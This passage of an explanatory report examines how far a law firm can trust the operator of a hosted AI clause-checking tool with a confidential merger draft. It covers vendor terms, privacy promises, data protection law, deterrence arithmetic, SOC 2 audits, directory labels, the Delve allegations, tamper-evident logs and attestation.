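| Limit on data | Use requests only as needed to answer them or obey the law | Collect only what the tool needs, and no extra conversation data, "even for logging purposes" |
| Privacy policy | Must cover data types, purposes, recipients, retention and user controls | Must explain collection, use and retention |
| Health records and payment card data | Banned | No general ban, but developers must handle sensitive data responsibly |
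| Security problems | The developer must promptly tell OpenAI about breaches | The developer must accept and investigate reports of vulnerabilities |
| Vendor's duty to monitor tools | None | None |
| Main sanction | Removal | Removal |

The privacy policy requirements come from OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover tools in its public directory, and from Anthropic's directory policy. Both vendors also require developers to follow their own published privacy policies, so what a developer states to users is also a promise to the vendor.

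The firm isn't a party to either vendor's contract with the operator, so whether it could enforce one depends on the contract's wording and governing law. The breach-reporting clause in OpenAI's contract, for example, requires the operator to contact OpenAI but doesn't mention the operator's users. A vendor could punish the operator on the firm's behalf, but it has no obligation to look for violations.

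The $100 liability cap in OpenAI's terms applies only to what OpenAI owes the developer, so it doesn't limit what the developer owes anyone. The developer also has to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim over the app, and developers make a similar promise to Anthropic. If the firm sued the vendor over a leaked draft, the operator might therefore have to pay the vendor's legal costs, but the firm would gain nothing from that clause.

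The firm can be worse off if the firm itself adds the checker to ChatGPT as a custom app. OpenAI then makes the firm responsible for ensuring that both the app and the application behind it comply with the developer terms, even though the firm can't observe the operator's conduct.

The firm's own contract with the operator is usually the most useful of the three because the firm can enforce it directly. A small customer will probably have to accept the operator's standard terms, but a large one could ask for a deletion deadline that includes backups, a list of subcontractors, prompt notice of any breach and the right to audit. It could also ask the operator to accept full liability for leaks of confidential documents. Directory terms are no substitute for this bargaining, since Anthropic does not negotiate them for standard listings. In the forwarding version, the operator's contract with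 LexModel also matters, and the firm would have to ask the operator to include suitable terms in it.

### A promise to keep nothing

Some operators make detailed promises. OmniDimension's *Privacy and telemetry* describes an MCP server through which agents reach the company's own service. OmniDimension says each call's inputs and outputs pass through the server's memory but are "not persisted at all". The logs record the tool's name, the user's ID, the result code and the call's duration. OmniDimension stores access tokens only as hashes, from which nobody can practically recover the token.

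A user can't check any of this from the client. OmniDimension does publish the source code and names the file to inspect, so a programmer could confirm that the published version keeps nothing. To confirm that the company runs that version, the programmer would need remote attestation and a reproducible build, neither of which the page mentions.

The promise is also narrow, covering only what the MCP server stores. The hosted server is a proxy that passes each call to OmniDimension's main API and relays the answer. The page does not cover what the system behind the proxy stores, so a user who cares about deletion would need a second promise for that system.

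Still, a specific promise is more useful than a vague one. If OmniDimension's server turned out to store inputs, a customer or regulator could point to the exact sentence that was false, whereas no one could disprove an operator's statement that it takes privacy seriously.

### Privacy settings along the route

Users can sometimes choose what a company promises about their data by changing a setting. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented privacy settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Eighteen of the products let users control which connectors and third parties receive data. Fourteen let users opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising, out of 29 to which that setting could apply. Only six of the 30 let users opt out of having people at the company read their material. The documentation didn't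 state the default for 60% of the settings.

These settings become harder to rely on when a request passes through several companies. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, says it stores prompts and answers only if users opt in, though it always keeps some data about each request. Users can separately exclude providers that train on their inputs, or require ones that store nothing. Kochar and colleagues did not test whether the providers comply. They point out that a provider's promise to store nothing doesn't cover the forwarding service's logs.

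They built prototypes that attach a user's preferences to each call. MCP has no field for privacy preferences, so they used its general field for additional information. In one scenario, an agent used its provider's software to research a phone on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honored the preference stopped logging, but the provider's log hardly changed. As the researchers acknowledge, a server's confirmation that it received the preference doesn't establish that it complied.

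### How well policies match practice

The best evidence on tools for AI agents is rather old. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) studied 4,592 "Actions", the outside tools that developers could connect to customized versions of ChatGPT. In May 2024 they collected each tool's privacy policy and its specification, which lists the data the tool requests. They then used a language model to judge whether the policy disclosed each type of requested data clearly, vaguely, ambiguously, incorrectly or not at all.

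Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. When vague disclosures are also counted, almost half the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected. One company's policy stated that it collected no personal information from its customers, but the tool asked for users' fitness level.

Many of the policies were of little use. Wu and colleagues could retrieve one for 94% of the Actions, but nearly 39% of the policies appeared under more than one Action. Among policies that appeared at least four times, about a third belonged to an outside service such as Google or GitHub, and 27% were blank. A few links led only to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records who opened the page.

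In a manual check, the automated comparison was about 87% accurate, and about one in seven of the mismatches it flagged was a false alarm. Carelessness probably explains many of the real mismatches. Some developers had apparently left OpenAI's example Actions in their products by accident, which suggests they weren't experienced programmers.

Other studies of the same kind of tool found similar problems. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) classified 29.27% of the Actions it examined as collecting more sensitive data than they needed. Most of these came from lesser-known services. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit in which more than 37% of customized ChatGPTs had disclosures that did not match the data they transmitted.

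Researchers have also compared phone apps' privacy policies with the data the apps actually handle. According to *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (2026), a study of 13,796 Android apps called PoliCheck found that up to 42.4% misrepresented or omitted some of their data flows. Popularity is a poor guide to which apps to trust. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), which compares privacy policies with the data labels in Google's app store, found high-risk apps at every level of user ratings and downloads.

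These figures probably all understate the problem for hosted tools. A researcher can run a phone app on a test phone and see which companies it contacts, but the clause checker's only visible transfer is the one to its operator, which the firm already knows about. The studies of Actions likewise compare policies with what the tools request, so they would not detect an operator that disclosed every item accurately and then sold the data.

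*Disclosure Divergence* gives an example of data passing to another company after that first transfer. The store label for ChatGPT's Android app listed only device and similar identifiers as data it might share with other companies. A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, later showed how much personal and device data such a partner can hold.

### What the law adds

Data protection law can impose duties that the operator never agreed to. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), these duties depend on whether the operator is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and the processor with specific terms.

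| | Operator as the firm's processor | Operator as an independent controller |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | Only on the firm's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise | For its own purposes, if it has a legal basis for them |
| Subcontractors | Needs the firm's authorization and must impose the same duties on them | Chooses them itself, within the law |
| End of the service | Deletes or returns the data, as the firm chooses | Keeps the data as long as its own purposes require |
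| Proof of compliance | Must give the firm the necessary information and allow audits | Answers mainly to regulators and the people the data describe |

The processor's duties are much closer to what the law firm wants. But the firm doesn't get them through OpenAI, because under the OpenAI developer terms neither the developer nor OpenAI processes personal data on the other's behalf. To get them, the firm has to sign its own Article 28 contract with the operator. If the operator then used the data for its own purposes, the law would treat it as a controller for that use, and the operator could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

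The GDPR covers only personal data, however. The draft contains some, such as the names and salaries of Orrin's managers, but the $412 million price isn't personal data, so the firm needs an ordinary confidentiality clause to cover it.

US law requires a comparable contract, called a "business associate agreement", between a hospital and any company that handles patient records on its behalf. The agreement limits how the company can use the records and requires it to report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. OpenAI offers such an agreement for its healthcare version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI's developer terms forbid apps to process patient records, so a hospital can't extend its agreement with OpenAI to a hosted tool.

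The American rules also don't cover many companies that collect health information directly from consumers. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of 25 mental health apps, says that a licensed therapist who reveals a patient's information commits a serious violation, but nothing inherently stops an app from sending users' data to advertisers or AI companies.

Regulators can act against these companies for breaking their own privacy promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the dating app OkCupid of violating its privacy policy by giving an unrelated company access to users' photos and locations. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) dates the sharing to 2014 and says OkCupid allegedly tried to obscure the relationship when *The New York Times* asked about it. The proposed settlement came on 30 March 2026, according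 to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). It prohibits further misrepresentation but includes no financial penalty.

In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers, an online health provider, for allegedly sharing customers' medical information with advertising platforms despite its privacy claims. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the complaint also covers a Meta system that receives data directly from a company's server. Customers can't see such transfers from their own devices, so this case resembles the clause checker more than most do. The case also suggests that regulators can uncover server-side sharing that outsiders would miss, though the allegations are still unproven.

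The amounts vary a lot. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that in November 2026 FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors. That sum would be trivial for FedEx but could bankrupt a small operator. Fines go to the government, so they may deter a leak without compensating its victims.

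Disclosure duties can also weaken. In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a policy requiring health apps to notify users of breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

Legal duties seem to affect what companies write. *PrivAudit* (2026) examined 933 website privacy policies and found that 77.1% of those subject to California's privacy law described a way to opt out of data collection, compared with 57.1% of the others. Some of the difference may be because the law applies to larger sites, which tend to earn more from sharing data.

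### When an honest operator can't keep its promise

A court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected but had to comply, and the duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September. The order did not affect business customers who had arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data.

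A court could order the clause checker's operator to stop deleting drafts, even if the operator has promised to delete each one after 30 days. The computing version is less exposed because it can discard the draft as soon as it has replied. Obeying such an order wouldn't breach OpenAI's developer terms, which allow any processing the law requires.

Insolvency creates a different problem, because customer data may pass to a new owner. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 while holding the data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement had allowed it to transfer personal information in a bankruptcy sale. A court approved a sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, which promised to keep the existing privacy policies, though another buyer might not have.

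If the clause checker's operator went bankrupt, whoever managed its assets would have a duty to raise money for its creditors, and a collection of merger documents might attract bids. A contract could require the operator to delete the drafts before any sale, but a bankruptcy court might not fully enforce that requirement. The risk is greatest for the version of the tool that stores drafts.

Operators also write exceptions into their promises. Kochar and colleagues found that Google keeps all prompts and outputs from the developer version of its Gemini models for 55 days to detect misuse. Users who have turned off Gemini's activity history still hand over their last 24 hours of chats when they submit feedback. A law firm would need to check whether "no retention" in an operator's terms has similar exceptions for security, feedback or legal demands.

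### When a breach pays

Suppose that a trader offers the clause checker's operator $50,000 for the Halden draft. If the operator cares only about money, a breach doesn't pay as long as

G < p × L

where G is the operator's gain, L is the loss it suffers if the breach has consequences, and p is the probability that it does. With G at $50,000 and L at $1 million, p must exceed 5%.

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Probability needed to deter a breach |
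|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1 million | More than 5% |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | More than 25% |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | None is high enough |
| $600,000 | $1 million | More than 60% |

A p of 5% is harder to reach than it may sound, because the firm must discover the leak, prove that the operator was responsible, and enforce a penalty. If the chance of discovery is 20%, and the chances of proof after discovery and enforcement after proof are each 50%, then p is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, and the operator would break even.

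Proof is especially difficult in a merger because many people have the draft, including Orrin's lawyers and both sides' bankers. If the share price jumps before the announcement, any of them could have leaked it. A canary that only the clause checker received could help with both discovery and proof. If it doubled the chance of discovery to 40%, p would rise to 10% and the expected loss to $100,000.

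The third row of the table is realistic because software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the firm pays $10,000 a year for the checker, such a clause caps L at $10,000, and the operator profits from the sale even if discovery is certain. In many legal systems, a cap doesn't protect a party that deliberately breaks a contract, but the firm then also has to prove intent.

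Delay weakens deterrence too. In the OkCupid case, about 12 years passed between the alleged sharing and the settlement. For an operator that discounts future losses at 10% a year, a loss of $1 million in 12 years equals a loss of about $319,000 today. The probability needed for deterrence then rises from 5% to almost 16%.

### Reputation and insolvency

Damages are only part of what an operator can lose. Customers may leave after a leak even if nobody goes to court, and a liability cap doesn't limit those losses. If R is the value of the lost business and q is the probability of losing it, the condition becomes

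G < p × L + q × R

Suppose L is capped at $10,000 and p is 5%, so the expected legal loss is $500. If the operator's future business is worth $2 million, a q of 2.5% is enough to make a $50,000 sale unprofitable. This condition is much easier to meet, and the risk of losing future business probably does more than the contract to keep established operators honest.

Directories strengthen this effect. OpenAI and Anthropic can remove a tool at any time and for any reason, so they can act on evidence that wouldn't persuade a court. OpenAI also verifies the identity of developers in its directory, which makes it harder for a removed developer to return under a new name. An anonymous operator outside the directories has less to lose, and Padilla's scans showed how quickly servers can disappear.

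Reputation gives less protection when the public can't connect the leak to the operator. Both p and q depend on somebody noticing, and a sale to one discreet trader may never be discovered. In that case the expected loss is close to zero, however large L and R are.

The operator's assets also limit how much a contract can deter it. A company can't lose more than it has, so if it owns $40,000, a contract that promises $1 million in damages deters its owners no more than one that promises $40,000. Even if the company were certain to be caught, damages alone wouldn't make selling the data for $50,000 unprofitable. Personal criminal penalties, such as prison for helping someone trade on secret information, can still deter the owners. A failing company also has little future business to protect, so deterrence is weakest when the operator most needs the money.

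Compensation has the same limit. If the leak ruins a $412 million merger, Halden's losses could far exceed what a small operator could pay. Insurance might cover some of them, although policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

The calculation also assumes that whoever gains from the leak also bears the loss. An employee who secretly sells the draft keeps the $50,000, while the company faces the lawsuit. A badly configured backup can expose the draft without anyone having weighed the consequences. Liability can still give the company a reason to supervise its staff and protect its backups, if the penalty is large enough to justify the cost.

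## Audits, certificates and directory reviews

A contract deters an operator only if someone is likely to notice a breach. The law firm can't see inside the clause checker's server, but an outside reviewer sometimes can. Operators hire auditors, obtain certificates and submit their tools to directories, partly to reassure customers. How much the firm can conclude from a review depends on what the reviewers examined, when they examined it, and whose records they relied on.

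### What each kind of review covers

Most of these reviews look at controls, which are procedures or settings meant to reduce a risk. For example, a company might require a manager's approval before an employee gets a password to the production servers.

| Review | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer states |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the operator's controls on one date | The controls would meet the criteria if people followed them |
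| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls and how they worked over a period, often three to twelve months | The controls worked during that period |
| ISO 27001 certification | The operator's system for managing security risks | The system meets the international standard |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers can break in, within agreed limits and a fixed time | Which weaknesses they found |
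| Source-code review | Listed files in one version of a program | Which flaws they found, and often which ones the developer has fixed |
| Customer's inspection | Whatever the contract lets the customer see | Whatever the customer concludes |
| Directory review | The tool's listing and sometimes its behavior | The tool qualifies for a listing or a label |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations. A SOC 2 examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The law firm would want the report to cover confidentiality, but an operator can order one that covers only security.

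A SOC 2 Type I examination assesses whether controls are suitably designed, while a Type II examination also tests whether they operated effectively. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The auditor found the controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and concluded that they would do their job "if its controls operated effectively", but did not test whether they did.

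ISO 27001 deals less directly with how an operator handles any particular document. It requires an organization to identify its security risks, decide what to do about each one, and keep reviewing those decisions. The organization chooses which offices and services the certificate covers, and it may accept a risk instead of reducing it. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

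A source-code review comes closest to the firm's concern, because the reviewer reads the program that handles the draft, but it doesn't cover bugs in files outside its scope or in later versions. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask Delegation Framework Audit* (2024), a review of software for a cryptocurrency wallet, lists the files in scope and four flaws, two of them major. The developers fixed all four.

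An inspection by the customer can be much more specific. The firm could ask who opened draft 4 and demand every record of it, which no general audit would cover. But the operator has to agree to such an inspection in the contract, and a small customer will probably get a copy of the SOC 2 report instead.

### An audit of a company with a hosted tool

Windsor Group AG, a Swiss company with about 33 staff, collects marketing data for other businesses. It also runs a hosted tool, which agents connect to at the address on the *Windsor.ai MCP Server* page. The company's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) is a Type II report on security, covering 20 February to 20 May 2026. The auditor, Prescient Assurance, gave a favorable opinion on 29 July.

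The controls are sensible. Only the operations team has access to the production environment. Managers review everyone's access each quarter and remove a departing employee's access within 24 business hours. Management approves code changes before they go live. The report's intended readers include prospective customers, so a business could ask for a copy before sending the company any data.

The auditor checks the controls in a system description that management writes. The paragraph on the company's services mentions connectors, data pipelines and reports, but not the MCP server, so a customer who wants to use the server should ask whether the audit covered it.

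Prescient's examination did not cover the controls at Hetzner, the German cloud host that runs the company's production servers. Windsor Group AG assumes that Hetzner controls access to its data centers and reviews Hetzner's own audit reports once a year. METR's auditor left out Amazon in the same way. If the clause checker's operator had such a report, the firm would also need one for the cloud host and one for any company that receives the draft from the operator.

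A three-month audit period includes about one quarterly access review and may include no annual penetration test. If the period ends in May, a customer who sends data in December is relying on controls that the auditor has not tested since then.

Prescient warns that any system of controls has inherent limitations, including "human error and the circumvention of controls". The law firm's main worry is circumvention. Controls can stop an employee from opening the Halden draft without permission, but the operator's management grants that permission. If the owners decide to sell the draft, they can authorize the access, and the records will show it as approved.

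### Reasonable assurance and the arithmetic of samples

The AICPA's standard, as restated in *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, requires the auditor to "obtain reasonable assurance" about the subject of the examination. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, defines reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance".

One reason for the modesty is that auditors usually examine samples. If 1% of all accesses to customers' documents are improper and the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance that all 25 are proper is 0.99^25, or about 78%, by the same arithmetic as for canaries. The auditor therefore has only about a 22% chance of seeing at least one improper access.

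| Share of accesses that are improper | 25 examined | 60 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% |

A sample of 25 is therefore reasonably good at catching sloppy habits but likely to miss rare misconduct. The misconduct that concerns the law firm may happen only once. If the operator's staff opened documents 10,000 times during the period and one of those accesses was the theft of the Halden draft, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it. The auditor would also have to recognize the theft, and an employee who copies a draft to sell it may look just like one who opens it to fix a bug.

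These figures assume that the log is complete, but the operator keeps it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accesses are improper and the operator's software fails to record 80 of them. The log then has 9,920 entries, of which 20 are improper, and the auditor's chance of finding at least one improper access in a sample of 25 drops from 22% to about 5%. If the software omits all 100, the auditor could read every entry and find no improper access.

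Auditors can improve on random selection by concentrating on unusual accesses, such as downloads at night, or by comparing the operator's log with records kept by someone else, such as the cloud host. A customer with a right to inspect can do better by asking for every access to its own file. That may be only a dozen entries, which the customer can read in full, though the operator could still have left some out.

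### Labels in Anthropic's directory

Users of an agent are more likely to see a directory label than an audit report. Anthropic calls the tools in its directory "connectors" and uses three labels for them.

| Label | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and found that they met its directory policy at the time |
| Community | Screened the connector before listing it, without an in-depth review |
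| Custom | Nothing, because the user added the connector |

Most listings begin with an automatic scan. The developer gives Anthropic the server's address and links to its documentation and privacy policy, and answers questions about data handling, including whether the tool relies on a third party's service. The developer must also accept seven policies, one of which concerns collecting conversation data. If the scan finds no violation, the connector normally enters the directory with the Community label.

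Anthropic may then select a connector for Verified review if it seems highly useful to Claude's users. A reviewer runs a functional test of each tool. For the clause checker, the reviewer might submit a sample contract and confirm that the tool returns a list of risky clauses. A version that also kept a copy of every contract would pass the same test.

Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". The developer still operates the connector and can change its tools after the review. The label affects some features in Claude, such as whether a connector can show embedded websites. But once the user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. So the label reflects how closely Anthropic has reviewed a tool, which has little to do with how much confidential data the tool receives.

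A listing also does not necessarily establish who provides the tool. Anthropic has at some point stated in its documentation that it does not require developers to prove they own the web domain in their listing, unlike the open MCP registry, which does. Someone looking for a well-known clause checker would still need to check the address.

In this directory's listing for Windsor's product, *Windsor.ai*, Anthropic warns users that it can't verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same. A customer who wants more assurance has to ask Windsor for its audit report, since Anthropic's review was never meant to replace an audit.

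### The allegations against Delve

An audit report is only useful if an independent person did the work. Delve is an American company that helps businesses obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former customer, accuses the company of producing reports without genuine audits. The writer bases much of the case on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports.

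DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions. In each one, the auditor could not test whether the company deletes departing customers' data, because supposedly no customer had left. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the auditor's favorable conclusion before the company had described its system. DeepDelver also found a draft that included an auditor's report even though the company's name was given as "g", apparently a test entry.

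Delve denies the accusations. In April, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Delve's founders called them "a coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. But according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, published by the Mexican university UDLAP, chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve also dropped some audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits.

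No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter, and Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the claims as allegations in May. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common procedures, but they are a weaker explanation for identical findings about 259 companies, if the leaked files are genuine. A customer with only one of these reports would have had trouble noticing anything wrong, because the repetition is visible only across several.

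The accounting profession has acknowledged a problem of this kind, without naming Delve. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms. The AICPA considers that a firm's engagements don't meet professional standards if they have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm ignored each client's particular risks.

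Audit firms in the AICPA's program need another firm to review their work only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The AICPA now warns reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as an implausibly fast audit, the recommended response may include comparing about five engagements with one another. That should make copied reports easier to catch, but the operator still chooses and pays its auditor, and may prefer one that is quick and cheap.

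TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display, and told the public that it rechecked every site each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that the company had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without TRUSTe seals, using safety ratings based on factors such as spam and unwanted software. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. He attributed this to adverse selection: if a seal is easy to get, the sites that most need to look trustworthy have the strongest reason to buy one.

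That result dates from the 2000s and concerns a cheap seal for consumer websites, so it doesn't settle how reliable SOC 2 or ISO 27001 are, since both take considerably more work. It does show why a certificate can't stand in for trustworthiness, because its value as evidence depends on the effort behind it, which a customer often can't judge.

It would be difficult to fairly compare breaches at companies with and without SOC 2 audits. Careful companies may be more likely to seek an audit, so audited companies could have fewer breaches even if the audit did nothing. But companies often get audited because large customers demand it, and those customers' data attracts attackers. Audited companies also have better monitoring, so they notice breaches that others would miss. Any count of known breaches also leaves out the operator that secretly sells drafts, which is the case the law firm most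 needs to know about.

### What audits are good at

Audits are still useful, because much of the danger to the draft comes from carelessness. Employees leave and keep their passwords, or a developer turns on detailed logging to find a bug and forgets to turn it off. An auditor who checks the list of accounts, or a reviewer who reads the code, has a good chance of catching such mistakes.

There is plenty for a review to catch. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an automated analyzer to examine the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. The analyzer traces sensitive values, such as access keys and email addresses, to places where they could leak, including logs, error messages and the replies from the servers' tools. It filters out harmless lookalikes, such as a variable that counts a model's tokens.

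The researchers found possible leaks in 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. In one type of case, a server wrote its callers' access tokens to its log, where anyone who could read the log could take a token and use it. An operator could do this for months without meaning any harm. A feasible path through the code is not proof that data has leaked, and the tool can make mistakes, but each warning gives a developer a specific line to examine. (The analysis covers published code, and an operator may run something different.)

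Audits also make contracts easier to enforce. "Reasonable security" is hard to litigate, but the firm could require a yearly Type II report that includes confidentiality, covers the clause checker by name, and arrives within a month of completion. It could also reserve the right to cancel if the auditor finds that a control failed. The operator's management has to sign an assertion that the controls worked, so if they didn't, the firm has a dated false statement to show a court. That makes proof easier, and difficulty of proof was one of the things that weakened deterrence.

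Even a partial audit can deter an honest company's staff from snooping, because an employee tempted to look through merger documents doesn't know which 25 accesses the auditor will pick, or whether a colleague will question the access first.

### Tamper-evident logs and signed call records

An operator that keeps its own log can edit it before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by chaining the entries together with hashes. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the records, each new hash covers the latest record and the previous hash:

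hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose the log has 500 entries and the law firm saves the last hash, h₅₀₀. If the operator later deletes entry 212, which shows an employee opening the Halden draft, every hash from that point on changes and the recomputed chain no longer ends in the value the firm saved. Somebody other than the operator has to hold that value. Otherwise the operator can delete the entry, recompute the chain and present the result as the original.

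Signed call records add evidence about the rules in force. AgenTrust's cMCP, the gateway that checks an agent's calls inside protected hardware, produces records of this kind. As Siddique explains, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway loads a written policy, and the hardware includes the policy's hash in its attestation.
2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
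3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash-chained log.
4. It signs a record showing which tools ran, what it decided about each call and which policy it used.
5. An auditor, or anyone else with the record, checks it offline against the chip maker's keys.

By default the gateway signs one record per session, but users can configure it to sign one per call. Public logging of the records, which would let outsiders check them too, was still in development in July.

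Siddique contrasts a signed record with an ordinary log, which is "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it". With a signed record, the firm could show a court that its agent sent the draft to the clause checker at 2:14 p.m. and that an approved policy allowed the call. If the agent had tried to use a tool the firm had forbidden, the firm could also show that the gateway blocked the attempt.

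But the record ends at the gateway, so it doesn't cover what the clause checker's server did at 2:15. Moving the gateway's logging to the operator's side would help only with events that pass through the logger, and a program can copy the draft to another disk without reporting it. A complete, unaltered log of 500 calls is consistent with 500 secret copies. To rule those out, someone has to establish from the program's code that it has no unrecorded way to copy or send a document.

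### Tying an audit to the running code

A code reviewer can check what a program does with the documents it receives, but only for the version reviewed. Attestation can show whether the operator is running that version. To combine the two, an auditor would build the program from the reviewed source and sign a short statement with its measurement, the findings and an expiry date. A useful finding would be that the program keeps no documents and sends them nowhere else. A firm's client software would then send a document only to a server whose attested measurement has a valid statement from an auditor the firm trusts.

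A salesperson can keep using an ordinary SOC 2 report even if the operator rewrites the program the following week. Here, a rewrite would change the program's measurement, and the approval would lapse at once. Every release would therefore need a review, though an auditor who knows the program could concentrate on the changes.

Bicakci proposes extending this to individual decisions. In the design for grant applications, protected hardware signs a bundle for each application, containing hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the result. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency used the approved model on the right document, without seeing the secret scoring rules. With a similar bundle for the clause checker, the firm could check that the audited version had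 handled draft 4.

The bundle is limited by the hardware and the review it relies on. An auditor can reduce one of these limits by visiting the data center to check who has keys to the room, which attestation doesn't show.
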